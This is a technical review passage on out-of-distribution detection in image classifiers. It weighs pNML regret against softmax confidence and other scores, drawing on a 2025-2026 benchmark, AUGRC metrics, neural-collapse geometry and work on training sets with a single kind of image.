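These findings affect every detector in the 2021 tables, so they do not by themselves explain why regret beats softmax confidence. The cropped sets offer a partial check, because cropping involves no resizing. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, regret raises the TNR by 66 points on resized LSUN but by 37 on cropped LSUN. Artifacts may have inflated the gain on the resized set, although the other combinations of network and CIFAR set show a smaller difference or none. Regret beats softmax confidence on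 every cropped set, by 8 to 53 points, so artifacts alone do not explain its advantage.

Gram probably benefits more from them. It flags 97.1% of resized LSUN images on that DenseNet but only 65.3% of cropped ones. Sastry and Oore also found that a network's lower layers, which respond more to fine patterns than to objects, were the most useful for their method on every pair they examined.

Cropped patches are a limited substitute for a realistic test. Liang and colleagues found that cropped OOD sets tended to be statistically farther from CIFAR-100 than resized ones. They suggest this is because a cropped patch shows only local detail, while a resized photograph shows a whole scene, as CIFAR images do.

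### Missing tests

The tables contain no test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Both appear as OOD sets, but only for networks trained on images of house numbers, which look very different from either. This is the most serious gap in the evaluation, because the pair was already a standard near-OOD test and Sastry and Oore had reported that Gram performed poorly on it. The smoothness score also performs close to chance on this pair, so a detector has to pick up differences in what the images show.

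*CSI* also reports that a detector trained only on the cats in CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 91.9% against trucks but just 67.0% against dogs, although all three classes come from the same dataset and share an image format. High scores on noise, house numbers and shrunken scenes therefore don't show whether regret can separate classes as similar as cats and dogs.

The paper also doesn't include an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the method at a time. The score combines leverage, the classifier's probabilities, and the scaling of embeddings to length 1, and any of these could explain a given gain. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, softmax confidence tends to be higher for noise than for real photographs, so the original probabilities are unlikely to explain a perfect result on noise. Leverage is the most obvious explanation, but if the probabilities come from the scaled embeddings,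 as they do in PyTorch-OOD, the scaling could have contributed too.

It is also unclear whether the scaling helps on near-OOD images. *CSI* tested length and direction separately on networks trained without class labels, again with a single CIFAR-10 class as the ID set. The length of an image's feature vector alone gave an average AUROC of 92.7%, similarity in direction to the nearest training image gave 90.1%, and the two together gave 93.3%. These results may not hold for ordinary classifiers, but they show that length, which the 2021 method removes from the leverage before computing the score, can be at least as informative as direction.

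## Independent comparisons in 2025 and 2026

The researchers who proposed the last-layer regret also produced the 2021 tables and did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who did not help develop pNML, later compared it with 21 other scores, including softmax confidence. Their benchmark, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first appeared in November 2025, and they have since revised it.

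### Networks and datasets

The benchmark covers two main kinds of network. One is VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from random weights. The other is a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It is pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the ID set. The ID sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100, which is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones.

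The VGG-13 networks were trained in three ways. The first method trains the network with ordinary cross-entropy, then trains a small extra module to predict the probability of the true class. The second gives the network hints about the correct label during training when its confidence output is low. The third adds an "abstain" option to the classes. Each method therefore has its own confidence output, which counts as one of the 22 scores. With five random seeds per setting, the benchmark includes 280 VGG-13 networks and 40 transformers.

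Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID set in CLIP's embedding space. They combined four distances, two between whole datasets and two between OOD images and the ID classes.

| ID set | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SuperCIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | iSUN, LSUN (cropped and resized), SVHN | Places365 scenes, textures |
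| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, iSUN, LSUN (cropped and resized) | Places365 scenes, textures | SVHN |

The near group in the first row includes the pair missing from the 2021 tables, and the mid group consists of datasets those tables used. If the iSUN and LSUN images are the widely circulated copies, they have the same resizing artifacts.

### AURC and AUGRC

The benchmark reports two measures from research on when a classifier should withhold its answer. Both assume a system that accepts the inputs with the highest scores and rejects the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong. An accepted OOD input counts as wrong. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, instead averages the share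 of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. Lower values are better for both.

In the earlier example, four ID inputs have scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD inputs have scores of 0.97, 0.70 and 0.55. If the system accepts the top four inputs, one of them is OOD, so coverage is 4/7, selective risk is 1/4 and generalized risk is 1/7. AURC weights mistakes near the top of the ranking heavily, because at low coverage a single mistake is a large share of the accepted inputs.

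For OOD detection, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare OOD inputs only with ID inputs that the network classified correctly. AUGRC then has a simple relation to AUROC. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs in the test set,

$$\text{AUGRC}=\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC})+\frac{\pi^2}{2}$$

In the example, $\pi$ is 3/7 and AUROC is 2/3, which gives an AUGRC of 0.173. Because $\pi$ is fixed for one network and one OOD set, AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC. Its value depends strongly on the mix of inputs. A detector with an AUROC of 90% has an AUGRC of 0.066 if 30% of the inputs are OOD and 0.204 if 60% are. The benchmark multiplies these values by 1,000, so they become 66 and 204.

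### Groups of tied winners

The benchmark ranks the scores from best to worst within each combination of network, OOD set and measure, instead of averaging AUGRC over datasets. A Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, pairwise tests determine which scores differ. The winners are the best-ranked group in which no two scores differ significantly.

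A score can miss the winning group even if it is statistically tied with one of its members. One worked example compared six scores for detecting a classifier's mistakes on CIFAR-10. An entropy-like score called GEN had an average rank of 1.7, the network's learned confidence output 2.2, and softmax confidence 3.1. Softmax confidence was statistically tied with the learned output but not with GEN, so the winning group included only GEN and the learned output.

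Comparing 22 scores involves 231 pairs, and the main results do not correct for that many tests. After a correction, the average winning group for OOD detection grows from 2.8 scores to 5.0, and no score drops out. A score's absence from the winning group is therefore weak evidence that it is worse. The ranks also don't show how much the scores differ in performance.

### Where pNML and softmax confidence stand

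The table lists the scores that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier name as the main winners.

| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on ID images | GEN, softmax confidence, learned confidence | GEN, softmax confidence |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | PCA error, ViM, pNML, NNGuide, maximum logit, Mahalanobis++ |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, Energy | Kernel PCA error |
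| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

Softmax confidence is still among the best methods for detecting ordinary classification mistakes, but it does not repeatedly rank first for OOD detection on either kind of network. GEN, which ties for first at detecting mistakes, sums $p^\gamma(1-p)^\gamma$ over the largest class probabilities, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Most of the VGG-13 winners use the last layer's weights or logits. The maximum logit is the largest $z_k$. Like energy, it keeps the absolute level of the logits, which softmax discards. CTM is the cosine similarity between the embedding and the closest class weight vector. fDBD averages the embedding's distances to the boundaries between the predicted class and every other class, then divides that average by the embedding's distance from the mean training embedding. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the embedding's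 similarity to its nearest training embeddings, giving more weight to confidently classified neighbors.

On transformers, most of the winning methods measure how much of a new embedding lies outside the main directions of the training embeddings. Residual is the length of this outside part, and ViM combines that length with energy. PCA error divides the same length by the length of the whole embedding, while kernel PCA error measures the outside part after a nonlinear transformation. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, computed after scaling all embeddings to length 1.

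pNML fits well in this company, since leverage also rises when an embedding points where the training embeddings vary little. The benchmark files pNML with the scores based on network outputs, but on transformers it wins alongside the scores based on embeddings. That suggests leverage contributes much of its success there, although the benchmark does not test leverage and the class probabilities separately.

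pNML did best on near-OOD images. In a side analysis with 20 of the scores, only pNML and PCA error were in the winning group for transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as the OOD sets. This is the first evidence in the works discussed here that the regret can be competitive on such a hard test. However, TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so pretraining had already exposed the transformers to its classes.

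The far-OOD results are less uniform. pNML ties for first with Residual and ViM when CIFAR-10 is the ID set, but only Residual and ViM come first when it is CIFAR-100. Across all combinations of transformer and OOD set, pNML was the single best score in 8% of cases, compared with 22% for kernel PCA error, 18% for Residual and 11% for ViM. If all 21 scores available for transformers were equally good, each would come first in about 5% of cases.

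The revised paper lists individual values for pNML and softmax confidence side by side for only one case, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with iSUN scenes as the OOD set:

| Score | Rank among 22 | AUGRC (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| CTM | 1 | 175.9 |
| NNGuide | 2 | 175.9 |
| Energy | 7 | 179.1 |
| Softmax confidence | 14 | 180.2 |
| pNML | 17 | 184.7 |
| GradNorm | 22 | 226.1 |

The gap of 4.5 between pNML and softmax confidence means that pNML trails by at least 1.8 AUROC points, because the first term of the AUGRC formula multiplies any difference in AUROC by $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is at most 0.25. This result comes from a single network, chosen to illustrate a calculation, so it is weak evidence about average performance. But it shows that regret does not always outperform softmax confidence.

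Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated the analysis with FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that pass when 95% of ID inputs do. The score that won under AUGRC stayed in the winning group in 83% of 48 combinations of network type, training method, ID set and OOD group. The winning groups grew from an average of 2.5 scores to 4.1, so using a single threshold mostly produced more ties.

### Comparing these results with the 2021 figures

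Subtracting the gain found here from the 2021 gain of regret over softmax confidence would not show how much the earlier gain was exaggerated, because the results are reported differently. The 2021 tables report AUROC and TNR for each pair of datasets, while the benchmark mostly reports ranks among 22 scores. A score can fall from second place to tenth because it got worse or because eight better ones joined the comparison. NNGuide, CTM and fDBD all appeared after 2021.

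Even an AUROC recovered from AUGRC would measure something slightly different, because the benchmark leaves out misclassified ID images. Those images tend to have low softmax confidence and high regret, so they caused false alarms for both scores in the 2021 tests, and leaving them out makes both scores look better.

The networks differ too, and in 2021 regret did far better on DenseNet-100 than on ResNet-34. Neither design is in the new benchmark.

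The score itself may also differ. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's formula for pNML scales the training embeddings to length 1 but not the test embedding. If their code does the same, short test embeddings look more familiar than they should, which is the problem Bibas and colleagues introduced the scaling to avoid. Unlike the version in PyTorch-OOD, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's formula keeps the separate case for embeddings outside the training span. That case needs a numerical cutoff because rounding errors almost always leave a tiny component outside the span.

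### Keeping only the main directions

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to improve the scores by filtering the embeddings first. They kept only the part of each embedding that lay along the principal components of the training embeddings, which are the directions of greatest variance. The table gives the average reduction in AUGRC (× 1,000), so positive numbers are improvements.

| Score | Filter | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
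|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Components of all training images | +0.07 | +0.55 |
| Softmax confidence | Components of the predicted class | −1.33 | +0.22 |
| pNML | Components of all training images | −18.3 | −20.2 |
| pNML | Components of the predicted class | +6.7 | +1.4 |

Filtering with the components of all training images barely changes softmax confidence but makes pNML much worse. By the AUGRC formula, its loss of 18.3 corresponds to roughly 7 AUROC points or more. This is probably because leverage is most sensitive to low-variance directions, which the filter removes. If so, much of what pNML detects lies in directions that hardly matter for classification.

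Filtering with the components of the predicted class improved pNML on VGG-13 in 40 of 48 comparisons. When every score could use its best filter, pNML joined two winning groups that it had missed before. The ordinary leverage pools all classes into one matrix, so this filter may help by restoring some class information. On transformers, the filter improved pNML on average but made it worse in 23 of 32 comparisons, and the overall effect was not statistically significant.

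### Neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference in the best-performing methods between network types to neural collapse, a pattern that often develops late in training. The embeddings of each class cluster around their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equal in length and separated by equal angles, and each class's weight vector in the last layer aligns with that class's mean.

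The two kinds of network differ most in this alignment. The benchmark measures it by scaling the matrix of weights and the matrix of class means to length 1 and taking the squared distance between them, which is 2 minus twice their cosine. Depending on the ID set, the distance for VGG-13 averages 0.03 to 0.13 (a cosine of about 0.94 to 0.98). For the transformers, it averages 0.85 to 1.27 (a cosine of about 0.37 to 0.57).

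In a collapsed network, a class's weight vector is a good prototype for its images, which favors CTM. Energy and the maximum logit also work, but they grow with the length of the embedding, so they can score a far-OOD image as in-distribution if its embedding is unusually long. CTM ignores length, and fDBD corrects for it. Fine-tuned transformers keep many directions from pretraining that the new task does not use. The weight vectors contain little information about those directions, so scores that measure unexplained parts of the embedding do better.

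The evidence for this account is a correlation. Networks with similar geometry tend to have similar rankings of the 22 scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the type of network and training. The researchers also trained a model on VGG-13 data to recommend about eight scores for a new network from its geometry alone. On ResNet-18 networks, the average gap between the best recommended score and the best available one was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for CTM. But on transformers, a random list of the same length did better than the recommendations.

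The geometry measurements barely helped predict when pNML would do well. The model's weights on these measurements were all close to zero for pNML, so its predicted performance hardly changed from one network to another.

Judging by the leverage formula, collapse could still hurt pNML in one way. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has collapsed completely, so that all the training embeddings of each class coincide, and the ten class means have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Every embedding of length 1 within their span then has the same leverage, as in the earlier example with two such classes, so leverage can separate inputs only by the part of their embeddings outside the span. In a network that has nearly collapsed, the outcome depends on very small eigenvalues, which may reflect real structure or rounding error. This fits the pattern in the benchmark, but nobody has shown that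 it explains the VGG-13 results.

The researchers list several limits of their work. The main study covers small images, two main architectures and three training methods, and they tuned the scores for AUGRC. They did not compare how much computation the scores require, which matters for those that search through stored training embeddings. Distances measured with CLIP may also not match how difficult images are for a particular classifier. Testing whether collapse causes the rankings to change would require controlling the degree of collapse during training.

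### Softmax confidence on ImageNet

An appendix to the benchmark applies 21 of the scores to 47 pretrained ImageNet classifiers and eight OOD sets. Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of the cases. But on the two near-OOD sets, which contain the hardest images to detect, the best single score to use across all the networks was softmax entropy, which is computed from the class probabilities alone. CTM, which was strong on VGG-13, was a poor choice on these two sets.

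How a network is trained affects OOD detection even when its design stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a 2026 study by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger that applied 21 post-hoc detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. No detector was best for all 56 networks. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy from adversarially trained networks up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain further accuracy through strong regularization, such as blending pairs of training images.

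### Training sets with one kind of image

CIFAR and ImageNet contain varied photographs, but many practical classifiers are trained on only one kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that this lack of variety makes out-of-distribution detection harder. Features that mark an image as a tissue slide are the same for every class, so they do not help tell the classes apart, and training does not reward preserving them.

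To check this, they computed the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variance. On six of their eight datasets, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The last layer responds almost only to these class directions. The researchers proved that if ID and OOD embeddings are also similar along these directions, the distributions of softmax confidence and energy must be nearly the same for both. They present the result as an explanation of why detectors fail and do not claim that the bound is tight. In their tests, ordinary networks sometimes accepted more than half of the OOD images as ID at 95% TPR, even when the images came from a completely different domain.

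Some signal survives outside the class directions. On the six collapsed datasets, OOD embeddings had a larger share of their length outside these directions than ID embeddings in 28 of 30 tests. Leverage could amplify such small differences because it divides by the variance in each direction, but without a ridge penalty it also amplifies noise. A ridge penalty would cap the amplification, as Yang and colleagues show for the regularization commonly added to the Mahalanobis distance.

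Their conclusion seems to contradict the good performance of CTM and fDBD on collapsed VGG-13 networks, but the two studies measure different things. A score can rank first on a given network and still detect OOD inputs poorly. The variety of the training images may also matter. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a 2025 experiment by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved OOD detection, so the effect of collapse remains unsettled.

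Features from a network trained on more varied images are much better at detecting images from other domains than unseen classes within the same domain. At 95% TPR, detection with features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without class labels, missed 1.09% of images from other domains but 81.21% of images from unseen classes within the same domain. Yang and colleagues therefore trained ordinary classifiers to reproduce the parts of DINOv2's features that do not distinguish the classes. With ResNet-50, this lowered the FPR95 of three distance-based scores on other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points.

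Shah's apple-leaf classifier was also trained on a single kind of image. At 95% TPR, its softmax confidence flagged almost none of the cars or flowers. Shah then fine-tuned the network to give flat predictions on 1,600 unrelated photographs, which raised the softmax score's AUROC from worse than chance on both sets to 0.873 on cars and 0.826 on flowers. Fine-tuning for the energy score with the same photographs gave higher AUROCs of 0.938 and 0.952, but lowered balanced accuracy from 93.4% to 92.3%. Shah did not test a regret score on this network.
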